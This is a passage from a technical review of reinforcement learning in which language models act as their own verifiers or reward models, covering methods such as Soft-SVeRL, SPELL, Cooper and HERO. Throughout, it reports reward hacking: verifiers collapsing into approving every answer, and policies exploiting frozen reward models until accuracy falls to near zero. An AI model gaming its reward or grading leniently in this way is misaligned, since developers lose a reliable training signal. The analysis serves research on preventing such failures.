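At each step the run also draws labelled items from the gold and replay stores. The model grades each one several times and earns 1 for every verdict that matches the label. These rewards make up the verifier's objective, J_ver. The rewards for written answers make up J_gen, and J_part measures how often the verifier says yes on the items that the penalty covers. One update to the shared parameters then aims to increase:

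J_gen + λv × J_ver − λp × J_part

The weight λv sets the influence of the labelled examples, and λp sets the influence of the penalty. The penalty reuses votes the model already produced for the reward, so it needs no extra grading.

Dash and colleagues motivate the penalty with a known result about reinforcement learning. If training maximizes reward R while penalizing distance from a reference model, the best possible policy gives answer y the probability

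π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/T) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference model, T sets the strength of the distance penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A good verifier should give rewards under which this policy is likely to write answers known to be good. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the verifier's parameters gives:

change in log π*(good answer) = (1/T) × (change in R for the good answer − average change in R over the policy's own answers)

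If the verifier raises its scores for every answer by the same amount, the two terms cancel and nothing improves. The second term comes from Z and lowers the rewards of the answers the policy currently writes. J_part roughly approximates this term, but it covers only answers that failed an item, because lowering approval everywhere would also suppress correct approvals. The derivation is a motivation, not an exact description of the run, since Dash and colleagues trained without a penalty on distance from a reference model.

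The penalty may also apply to more items than intended. The paper describes it as acting on items with mixed votes, but the algorithm selects every item with at least one yes vote in a failed answer. In the Paris example with one yes vote on item 3, it also selects items 1 and 2, which the verifier was right to approve. Replay then trains the model to say yes to these items while the penalty trains it to say no. If the algorithm compares the votes on each item only with one another, three identical votes cancel out and the conflict disappears, but the published steps don't specify whether it does.

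The penalty cannot undo a complete collapse. Once the verifier approves every item, no answer counts as failed, so the penalty has no effect. New replay labels are then all "yes", so only gold examples labelled "no" can provide new correction.

### Results after 100 steps

Dash and colleagues compared four versions of the method, each after 100 steps of training:

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
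| Gold examples, 3 votes, λp = 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, λp = 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Gold examples and replay, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Gold examples and replay, 8 votes | 77.02% |

All four versions improved on the initial model, and the weaker penalty did better than the stronger one. Dash and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty suppresses yes votes that the policy needs as a signal. Replay added 0.7 or 1.5 points, depending on the penalty weight.

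The differences between neighbouring rows are small. On 541 prompts, a single score of about 76% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, if each prompt counts as passed or failed. Comparing versions on the same prompts reduces this uncertainty, but Dash and colleagues report the best run from a sweep of learning rates for each setting, which can inflate any of the scores. The total gain of 3.1 points, or about 17 prompts, is better evidence than the order of the versions.

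Every version in the comparison had both gold examples and a penalty, so the results do not show whether gold examples would be enough alone, or whether replay would work without them. These runs lasted 100 steps, while the run without safeguards lasted 400, so the safeguards could have only delayed a collapse that a longer run would reveal.

Other sources of reward give a sense of how much the model could have gained:

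| Source of the reward | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.83% |
| The model itself, best version of Soft-SVeRL | 100 | 77.02% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.00% |
| Rule-based check | 200 | 87.20% |

Soft-SVeRL achieved about a quarter of the gain from the rule-based check, in half as many steps. It beat the frozen copy by 3.2 points, but training the verifier may not account for all of that difference, because Dash and colleagues used one vote per item by default with untrained verifiers, while the best version of Soft-SVeRL used eight. Both separate verifiers did much better than self-grading, so a developer with access to a stronger judge has little reason to choose self-grading for accuracy alone.

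The method also relies on more outside help than its name, "self-verified", suggests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and their quality mattered. With GPT-OSS-20B as verifier, replacing them with checklists written by the initial Command R7B lowered the result from 82.41% to 75.07%. Dash and colleagues also needed gold labels, but they don't report how many they had or who supplied them.

The experiments tested the method on one model and one family of tasks. A program could check every requirement in those tasks, which made the collapse easy to measure but leaves open whether the method works for requirements that a program can't check, where it would be most useful. Splitting a judgment of an essay's persuasiveness into separate items, for example, may miss what makes the essay good.

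### Trusted labels and current outputs

Gold labels stay correct however much the model changes, but the stored answers resemble the policy's current writing less and less. Replayed answers stay closer to what the policy currently writes, but their labels come from the verifier they are supposed to improve.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports training a verifier on the policy's current outputs. Its 32-billion-parameter verifier learned from 18,774 answers written by the 1.7-billion-parameter policy it would grade. A third, larger model labelled these answers as right or wrong. Verifiers trained on other models' answers gave the policy a less useful reward. The gains also depended on the verifier being much stronger than the policy, an advantage that a model grading itself lacks.

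Chen and Pan show that a verifier's scores can become less reliable when it alone labels the current outputs. They trained their image generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps, keeping the judge frozen during each round. Between rounds, they updated the judge on the generator's latest images, using the judge's own labels. They measured how well its scores agreed with those of three independent image scorers, using rank correlation. Each update restored some agreement, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. Soft-SVeRL differs by adding gold examples and leaving out uncertain votes. Leaving out uncertain votes does not help with confident mistakes, so the gold examples probably protect more against this decline.

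Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, nevertheless successfully trained a verifier without any gold labels. Their single model writes 32 solutions to a math problem and takes the most common answer as provisionally correct. As verifier, it then checks up to eight solutions with that answer and drops the problem unless it approves more than half of them. On the remaining problems, it learns to approve solutions with the most common answer and to reject one with the rarest. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in grading its own solutions on the MATH-500 test rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

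This works because the labels come from how often an answer occurs, which is information that the verifier's own verdicts do not contain. The verifier in turn removes some problems on which the majority is wrong. During training of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of wrong majority solutions that the verifier rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it wrongly rejected about 5% of the correct ones. Freezing the verifier lowered that model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 69.0% to 64.6%. Gold labels are therefore not always necessary, but the method requires short final answers that a program can count, so it cannot replace gold labels for essays or advice.

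Pan and colleagues also found the opposite of always-yes collapse, with a verifier that came to reject nearly everything. In one comparison, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using majority answers as labels in an existing method that did not balance right and wrong examples. Its accuracy after revising rejected solutions fell from about 45% to almost zero. Their own method, which presents equal numbers of examples to approve and to reject, avoided this, but it also used a different training algorithm.

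The same imbalance could make the verifier in Soft-SVeRL collapse into always answering yes, since the algorithm has no balancing step. If 85 of every 100 labels are yes, a verifier that approves everything receives an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.5 if the two labels were equally common. The share of yes labels in replay also tends to rise as the policy improves, so the labels become less balanced even if they are all correct.

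When trusted labels are scarce, it matters which outputs receive them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of training on majority answers in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they assigned them at random. Chen and Pan had independent scorers grade only one image in 16, and used those grades directly as rewards. When they chose images that the current judge scored unusually high compared with an earlier, frozen version of itself, the generator did better than when they graded the same number on a fixed schedule. The advantage grew as outside grades became scarcer. Dash and colleagues used a fixed gold store, so they did not test whether new labels for suspicious outputs would help more.

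When problems have stored answers, a program can label every current output, so developers don't have to choose between trusted labels and recent ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had a model solve math problems and then grade its own solutions, with labels from a rule-based check. They left out problems that the model never solved and put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at grading another model's solutions rose from 59.8% to 65.7% after this training, but fell to 55.2% after training only to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 64.5% to 69.5% with training that included grading and to 68.8% with training only to solve problems, so learning to solve problems sometimes improves grading, but not reliably.

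## Grading the verifier on problems with known answers

Chen and colleagues found that a verifier can learn to grade math when a program labels the solutions. But the program can already grade those solutions without the verifier, so the labels are more useful if they also keep the verifier accurate on answers that no program can check.

Whether results on problems with known answers carry over to other tasks depends partly on what the verifier is given. A verifier given the stored answer only has to check whether the policy's answer means the same thing, while one given only the problem and the solution has to work out whether the solution is right. A verifier that grades essays has no stored answer, so results from verifiers that have one may not apply to it.

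### A rule-based check as a filter

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and Sun Yat-sen University, trained models to answer questions about long documents without human labels. Exact text comparison is too strict for such questions because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *SPELL* therefore needed a verifier to recognize correct answers however they are worded.

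One model plays three roles. As questioner, it reads a few documents from a larger set and writes a question with a reference answer. As responder, it receives the whole set and answers the question eight times. As verifier, it reads the question, the reference answer and one of the responder's answers, and decides whether the two answers agree. It does this eight times for each of the responder's answers, and an answer passes if at least five verdicts are yes.

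The verifier gives eight verdicts and receives a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the majority and 0 for each of the others. If six verdicts are yes and two are no, training makes the verifier more likely to answer yes, whether or not yes is correct.

A fixed program provides the outside check by accepting any answer that contains the reference answer word for word. Yang and colleagues keep the verifier's training examples on which the majority agrees with this program. They keep only a limited sample of the examples on which the two disagree, and the size of that sample depends on the number of questions.

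Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the responder names four different people or spellings:

| Answer | Program | Yes verdicts | Majority and program | Effect of training on this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | accepts | 6 of 8 | agree | more yes (right) |
| Irène Joliot-Curie | rejects | 2 of 8 | agree | more no (right) |
| Maria Skłodowska-Curie | rejects | 6 of 8 | conflict | more yes (right) |
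| Pierre Curie | rejects | 6 of 8 | conflict | more yes (wrong) |

The program cannot tell the last two rows apart. Removing most conflicts keeps the verifier from learning to accept Pierre Curie, but it also removes many of the correct but differently worded answers that the verifier is meant to recognize. When the majority is wrong, the filter can at best drop the example. The verifier never earns a reward for the opposite verdict, because the reward depends only on the majority. The known answer determines which examples the verifier learns from, but the labels still come from the verifier itself.

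Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average below covers several sets of questions about long documents. The other columns show scores on questions about financial reports, which have numerical answers, and on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Version | Average | Financial reports | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|
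| Before training | 38.2 | 38.4 | 45.1 |
| No verifier, program only | 44.0 | 39.4 | 60.4 |
| Verifier updated without the filter | 45.7 | 46.6 | 57.7 |
| Verifier not updated | 46.8 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| Full system | 47.2 | 45.8 | 63.1 |

Updating the verifier without the filter lowered the score by 1.1 points compared with not updating it at all, and by a modest 1.5 points compared with the full system. Nearly all of the 1.5-point loss came from questions that combine facts, where the unfiltered version scored even lower than the version with no verifier. On financial reports, the unfiltered version scored slightly higher than the full system.

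The collapse may need more training than this model received, since a full run lasted only about 70 steps, going by Yang and colleagues' timings. They mention that in exploratory runs a verifier trained only on its own majority vote eventually approved every answer, but they give no figures for those runs.

Most of the benefit came from adding a verifier, which raised the score by 2.8 points even without updates. Updating it with the filter added another 0.4 points, too little to be a clear gain without margins of error. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was already good at comparing an answer with a reference. Even without verifier updates, the model's grading may also have changed somewhat, because training on the other two roles alters the same parameters. These results suggest that the filter makes updating safe, but they give little indication of how much updating can achieve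 on a harder grading task.

They also tracked how often the verifier's majority disagreed with the program. The rate fell during training, which they took as a sign that the verifier was becoming more consistent with the rule. They note that the questioner may also have learned to write questions whose answers the program can match more easily, so the disagreement could fall even if the verifier didn't improve.

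The verifier added little when the outside judge was stronger. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B replaced the text comparison, the full system again scored 47.2, but removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.5 points instead of 3.2.

### An answer key written by the same model

The text comparison in SPELL is fixed, but the reference answers are not independent of the model, because the questioner that writes them shares its parameters with the responder and the verifier. Li and colleagues argue in their survey that a model that generates its own tasks still needs curated data, but for whatever turns its output into feedback rather than for the tasks. In SPELL, the reference answers serve that purpose.

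A wrong reference answer can mislead the responder without teaching the verifier anything false. Suppose the documents name Pierre Curie but the questioner writes "Marie Curie" as the reference. If the responder also answers "Marie Curie", the program and the verifier both accept it. The verifier's judgment is correct because the two answers match, but the responder is rewarded for a wrong answer and would get no reward for the right one. The reference answers are therefore only a partly external check. They can train the verifier to judge whether two answers agree, but they can't establish that the reference is true.

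Yang and colleagues limit the damage in two ways. They discard questions that the model can answer without the documents, and they reward the questioner most when about half of the responder's answers pass. They argue that a wrong reference answer usually leads nearly all answers to fail or nearly all to pass, so the questioner gains little from writing one. That argument is plausible for random mistakes, but weaker for a mistake that the model makes about half the time in both roles, because that mistake would earn the questioner the full reward.

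For comparison, they trained the same model on about 3,000 questions whose answers came from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 and were checked by GPT-OSS-120B. This run used only the text comparison as its reward and reached 45.9. The more independent answer key did not produce a better result, but the run also lacked a verifier and used a fixed set of questions, so this result does not isolate the effect of the key's quality.

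### From checkable prompts to open-ended answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI applies the idea to tasks that are much harder to check with rules in training Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. For math, logic, code and similar tasks, Moonshot uses programs to compute the policy's reward where it can. For creative writing and open questions, the model judges its own answers, and *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls the model in this role the critic.

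The critic first learns to judge answers by training on preference data, some public and some collected by Moonshot. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, and the critic compares them in pairs and ranks them using three kinds of written criteria: general values for the assistant, rules against known ways of exploiting the reward, and criteria that people wrote for particular types of request. Some criteria can be mandatory, but how the critic weighs the rest is not fixed.

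Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to prompts that a program can check. One simple way would be to show the critic a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem and reward it for ranking the correct one higher. The report does not specify the form of the labels, how often Moonshot updates the critic or what share of the critic's training uses these labels.

Moonshot claims in its report that this step transfers objective information about performance into the critic, improves its judgment on tasks without a checkable answer, and keeps its standards in step with the changing policy. The account of the method includes no ablation, so it doesn't compare this critic with one that stayed frozen or learned only from preferences.

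The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. It won 85.0% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, while DeepSeek-V3 won 59.3%. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard based on users' votes. These results come from the complete recipe, so they can't show what the math and code labels contributed. The preference data, the written criteria and the model's size could each explain much of the result.

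Yang and colleagues see their own ablation as support for Moonshot's approach. The ablation comes closer to a test than Kimi K2 does, because it compares filtered updates, unfiltered updates and no updates. But their verifier only had to generalize from exact matches to reworded versions of the same short answer, and ranking two short stories requires much more. Kimi K2 therefore shows that a developer has used the method at large scale, but the size of any benefit for open-ended tasks remains unmeasured.

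### Relying on the program's acceptances

A rule-based check can also be a poor source of labels if its two verdicts are not equally reliable. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested Math-Verify, a common program for checking math answers, on solutions with trusted labels:

| | Program accepts | Program rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 345 | 204 |
| Incorrect solutions | 15 | 534 |

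The program accepted 360 solutions, of which 96% were correct. It rejected 738, of which 28% were correct. It usually rejected these correct solutions because it could not extract or match an answer in an unusual format. Qwen3-4B, a language model that was given the reference answer, wrongly rejected only 6 of the 549 correct solutions, but it wrongly accepted 58 of the incorrect ones.

The formula for the remaining reward signal gives a J of 0.60 for the program and 0.88 for the language model, so the language model is the better grader overall. However, the program's acceptances are more reliable than the language model's. Hong and colleagues therefore use a learned reward model to grade the policy's answers, and use the program's acceptances as examples to keep the reward model up to date.

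The policy and the reward model are separate. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores them with the reference answer in view. These scores are the policy's reward. The program then picks out the solutions it accepts, and one of them, chosen at random, becomes the good example. A helper model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the program rejects the new version, it becomes the bad example, and otherwise the helper tries again. The reward model then trains to reduce

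loss = −log σ(score of the good example − score of the bad example)

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the good example scores one point higher than the bad one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so this training teaches the reward model to score good examples above bad ones without directly setting how high its scores are overall.

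The bad examples rely on the program's rejections, which are less reliable than its acceptances. But the helper has instructions to make the answer wrong, so a rejection is more likely to be correct here than for the policy's genuine attempts at a solution.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 math problems and compared this method with two alternatives, a frozen copy of the same reward model and the program alone. The figures are averages of accuracy on five math tests:

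| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For Qwen, Hong and colleagues print averages of 54.93% before training and 38.91% with the frozen reward model. Their five separate scores give the lower figures in the table.)

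With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed after about 120 steps, just as the reward rose to almost 1. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test did not reveal this failure. The frozen version graded 89.4% of the test solutions correctly, and the updated one stayed around 89.7% throughout training, yet only the updated one worked as a reward, while the frozen one failed badly. The difference must therefore lie mostly in how they graded the policy's current answers, which the fixed test did not contain. A developer who monitors a verifier only on old examples could miss such a failure.

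It is less clear why the updates worked. The bad examples are altered versions of correct solutions and need not resemble the outputs a policy produces when it exploits a reward model. Hong and colleagues attribute the result to a reward model that adapts as the policy changes, but they do not test which feature of the examples matters. The method also skips the reward model's update on any problem without an accepted solution, so the updates would stop if the policy stopped producing acceptable solutions.

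The gain over the program alone was only 0.5 points for each model. When Hong and colleagues rounded the learned scores to 0 or 1, Qwen's average was 57.9%, 0.4 points above its average with the program. So on problems with stored answers, the updates mainly prevented damage that a plain rule-based reward would not have caused. The updates would be more valuable on tasks where the program can't replace the reward model, but the experiment doesn't cover such tasks because this reward model always reads a reference answer.

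### Verifiers that do not see the answer

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trained a model to solve math problems and then grade some of its own solutions without a reference answer. A program gives each solution 1 if the final answer is right and in the required format, −0.5 if it is wrong but in that format, and −1 if the format is missing. The grading prompt explains these rules, and the model writes a critique and predicts the score. The model receives a reward if its prediction matches the program's score exactly.

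The label comes directly from the program, so it corrects the verifier even when all of its verdicts are wrong in the same way. The policy's reward also comes from the program throughout, so the model gains nothing by grading leniently. The experiment is therefore a clean test of whether known answers can teach grading, but it does not show how reliable the resulting verifier would be as a source of reward.

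Liu and colleagues compared it with training only on problem solving. On MATH-500 they found:

| Qwen2.5 model | Training | Problems solved | Solutions graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | solving only | 55.3% | 54.1% |
| 1.5B | solving and grading | 54.6% | 75.9% |
| 3B | solving only | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 3B | solving and grading | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| 7B | solving only | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| 7B | solving and grading | 74.8% | 83.8% |

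After training on solving alone, each model was about as accurate at grading solutions as at solving problems. A verifier that approved everything would get the same result, because it would be right only about the correct solutions. This suggests that practice at solving math had left the models with little ability to find their own mistakes. The labels gave them some of that ability, and the smallest model gained the most.

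Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's grading accuracy rose from 5% to 85%. But it solved only 2.9% of these problems, so it could have scored well above 85% by marking every solution wrong, provided its answers had the required format. The results on MATH-500 are better evidence because right and wrong solutions are more evenly mixed there.

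Learning to grade improved problem solving by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on average over five tests. It helped more when Liu and colleagues used the grades to weight the votes among several solutions. With four solutions per problem, weighted voting was 1.9 points more accurate than a plain majority vote for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.2 points more accurate for the 3-billion-parameter model.

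They also trained the verifier on a fixed set of solutions from the end of an earlier run instead of the model's current ones. Problem solving stayed about the same, but grading accuracy dropped considerably. This agrees with the evidence from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that a verifier learns best from the outputs it will grade.

RL Tango's separate verifier learns from the same kind of label. It comments on each step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict. Its reward depends on whether that verdict matches the known outcome, so nobody has to label the individual steps. The step comments can contribute to the policy's reward, although they are never checked directly against the known answers.

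In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to judge solutions and explain how to improve them. A second model, the actor, writes each solution and revises it using the critique. The actor stays frozen, so this is not co-training, but the experiment shows what kind of label a verifier needs.

A simple way to train the critic is to reward it when the actor's revised answer is correct. Xi and colleagues tried three versions of this reward, and each made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect solutions but worse at judging the other kind. Some critics became too cautious and didn't flag mistakes, while others found fault with correct work. A critic can earn this reward without judging accurately, for instance by encouraging the actor to keep its answers when most of them are already right.

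Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict on the original solution matches the program's. The second stage keeps this reward, adds another when the revision is correct, and applies a penalty to keep the critic close to the first-stage model. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on a set of math problems. The actor alone solved 36.9% of them.

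| Training of the critic | Correct after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Example critiques only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, but no verdict reward or penalty in the second stage | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

When the reward for verdicts stopped after the first stage, the share of correct verdicts ended 5.1 points lower than when the reward continued. A verifier that has learned to grade from known answers may therefore need them throughout training, at least if another reward is also changing it. The ablation also removed the penalty, so the lack of known answers may account for only part of the difference.

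Xi and colleagues also tested the critic on TheoremQA, a set of math, science and finance questions that was not in its training data. With a stronger actor, the share of correct verdicts rose from 24.4% after training on example critiques to 51.1% after both stages. The actor had answered only 21.6% of the questions correctly, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78.4% of the time. Labels from the training problems thus made the critic much less lenient on TheoremQA, but it still approved far too many wrong answers.

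Another experiment applied the method to news summaries, which have no stored answer. A separate reward model instead supplied the score that the critic had to predict. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale, so it learned to imitate the reward model. The experiment cannot show whether math labels improve judgments of summaries, because it used none.

Pan and colleagues took CoVerRL's labels from the most common answer among the solutions instead of from a stored answer, which stays correct even when most of the solutions are wrong.

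The following table compares the sources of the labels. The benefits are not on a common scale, since the models and tests differ.

| Work | Source of the verifier's label | What training updates | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The verifier's own majority, filtered by a text match with a self-written reference | One model in three roles | 1.5 points over unfiltered updates, 0.4 over no updates |
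| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Results on checkable prompts | Policy and critic | No ablation |
| Hong and colleagues | Solutions the program accepts, paired with altered wrong versions | Separate policy and reward model | 28.9 and 17.9 points over a frozen reward model, 0.5 over the program alone |
| Liu and colleagues | The program's score for each solution | One model in two roles | 8 to 22 points in grading on MATH-500 |
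| Xi and colleagues | The program's verdict on the original solution, with a later reward for correct revisions | The critic only | 4.4 points after revision over example critiques alone |
| Pan and colleagues | The most common answer | One model in two roles | 4.4 points in solving over a frozen verifier |

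## Combining a rule-based check with a learned score

A math problem with a stored answer can get two grades, one from a program and one from a learned verifier. Hong and colleagues used the learned grade as the policy's reward and the program to produce training examples for the verifier. Other developers merge the two grades into one reward. They can accept an answer if either grader accepts it, or add the grades with fixed weights. They can also use the program's verdict to set a narrow range of rewards and the learned score to rank answers within that range. Which method works best depends on the mistakes each grader makes.

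### Errors of checkers and reward models

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) measured these mistakes on 250 difficult math problems. Half of the problems have answers in formats that programs tend to reject, and a small language model almost never solves the other half. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 answers, about half of them correct.

The graders included three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to compare answers, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for math. Two of the rule-based checkers came from the open-source training framework verl. The reward model's score has no fixed upper limit, so a threshold must convert it to a yes or a no. The last column below is J, the share of the reward signal that remains after a grader's errors, which here equals the first figure minus the second.

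| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checker in verl | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Math-Verify module in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| General-Verifier, a language model | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
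| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones. The simple checker rejects correct answers over small differences in punctuation, and the Math-Verify library can reject an answer that lists the right values in a different order. By these rates, about 40% of the answers the library rejected were correct, as were about a quarter of those the best checker rejected.

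The best checker misses 32 of every 100 correct answers, while the reward model's weakness is accepting wrong ones. At a threshold of 1, the reward model accepts at least 23 of those 32 correct answers, but also almost half of all wrong answers. A higher threshold lowers both acceptance rates. The reward model's J is below the best checker's at every threshold, even though many of these problems are hard for programs to check.

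Rule-based checkers do much better on ordinary training problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's labels as the correct ones. Math-Verify accepted 94% to 95% of the correct answers on three collections of math problems and 88% on a harder one, Skywork-OR1. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes questions from physics and finance, it accepted only 47%. It also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, because they solve problems with more complicated answers. A checker that works well at the start of a run may therefore reject more correct work as the policy improves.

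### Four answers under three reward formulas

Suppose a question asks for an acute angle and the stored answer is π/4. The policy gives four answers, π/4, 45°, π/3 and π/6. The first two are correct, but a program that does not convert degrees to radians rejects 45°, a mistake that Huang and colleagues observed. A learned verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1 and accepts those that score at least 0.5. It scores the solution ending in π/3 too high.

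In the table, the weighted sum gives each grader half the weight. Under the band method, answers that the program rejects receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and answers that it accepts receive rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. If a band contains only one answer, that answer receives the band's lowest reward.

| Answer | Correct? | Program | Learned score | Either accepts | Weighted sum | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
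| π/4 | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 45° | yes | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| π/3 | no | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| π/6 | no | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages:

| Answer | Program alone | Either accepts | Weighted sum | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | +1.73 | +0.58 | +1.58 | +1.70 |
| 45° | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| π/3 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
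| π/6 | −0.58 | −1.73 | −1.19 | −0.89 |

Only the first method, which SPELL also uses by taking the larger of the two verdicts, makes 45° more likely. It also makes the wrong answer π/3 more likely by the same amount, because the program's rejection does not override the verifier's acceptance. The combined grader accepts at least as many wrong answers as either grader alone. With the best checker and the reward model at a threshold of 1, it would accept 46.4% of wrong answers. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its J would be only 0.54, compared with 0.68 for the checker alone. This method therefore needs a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers.

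The weighted sum penalizes π/3 less than it penalizes 45°, because the verifier gave π/3 a higher score. The ranking also depends on the scale of the verifier's scores. If they stay between 0 and 1, a weight above 0.5 on the program guarantees that every answer the program accepts outranks every answer it rejects. A reward model's raw scores are unbounded, so a rejected answer with a very high score can outrank an accepted one at any fixed weight.

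The band method prevents this, but it also keeps most of the program's false rejections. The correct answer 45° still has a negative advantage, though it is closer to zero than with the program alone. Even if the verifier had ranked 45° above π/3, it could have received no more than 0.10.

### How HERO sets the reward

The band method comes from HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which Tao and colleagues developed at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It first divides a prompt's answers into those the program accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's score s to a number q between 0 and 1:

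q = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant, as in GRPO. The reward is then:

r = −α + 2αq if the program rejects the answer

r = 1 − β + 2βq if the program accepts it

The constants α and β set the width of the two bands. The bands do not overlap as long as α + β is less than 1. Tao and colleagues set both constants to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check, and to 0.1 when the training set included problems that are hard to check.

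HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt and σ̄ is its running average over prompts. With w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, a prompt with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. If all its answers score nearly the same, the weight moves towards 0.5. The idea is to spend more of the training on prompts whose answers differ in quality. (The main text of the paper gives these constants, while its appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6.)

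The reward model stays frozen throughout, so HERO's results are about reward design and do not show how the method would work in co-training.

### What HERO achieved

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 math problems, after a short round of training on its own correct solutions. One set contained problems on which the model's solution had passed the checker, one contained problems on which it had failed, and the third combined half of each. They tested the policy on four collections of problems that a program can check and two that are hard to check, where GPT-4o compared its answers with the stored ones. The figures are average accuracy in percent:

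| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Program only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half and half | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half and half | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

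HERO did best in every row, and its largest gain came on hard-to-check tests after training on easy-to-check problems. Training on hard-to-check problems gave a worse result, even on hard-to-check tests. Tao and colleagues explain that the program accepts few answers to such problems, so its verdicts provide less guidance.

HERO's advantage may be smaller elsewhere. With the weaker model OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base and easy-to-check training problems, HERO scored 32.6% on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 30.3% for the program alone, and it did worse than the program on one of the two tests. With the Qwen model, a simpler method achieved more than half of HERO's gain. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acted as the verifier and gave yes-or-no rewards, the policy scored 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 57.1% for the program alone and 66.3% for HERO.

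In a separate analysis, training with the reward model alone collapsed on hard-to-check problems. The reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40, while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to almost zero by step 150. The main comparison lists 79.6% on MATH-500 for this kind of training, which suggests that it uses a checkpoint from before the collapse. On easy-to-check problems, training with the reward model alone stayed stable.

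Tao and colleagues also tried weighted sums and removed parts of HERO. All these runs used easy-to-check training problems. The last column covers only HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems from the error analysis, so it shows 73.2% for HERO instead of the 66.3% average over both hard-to-check tests.

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
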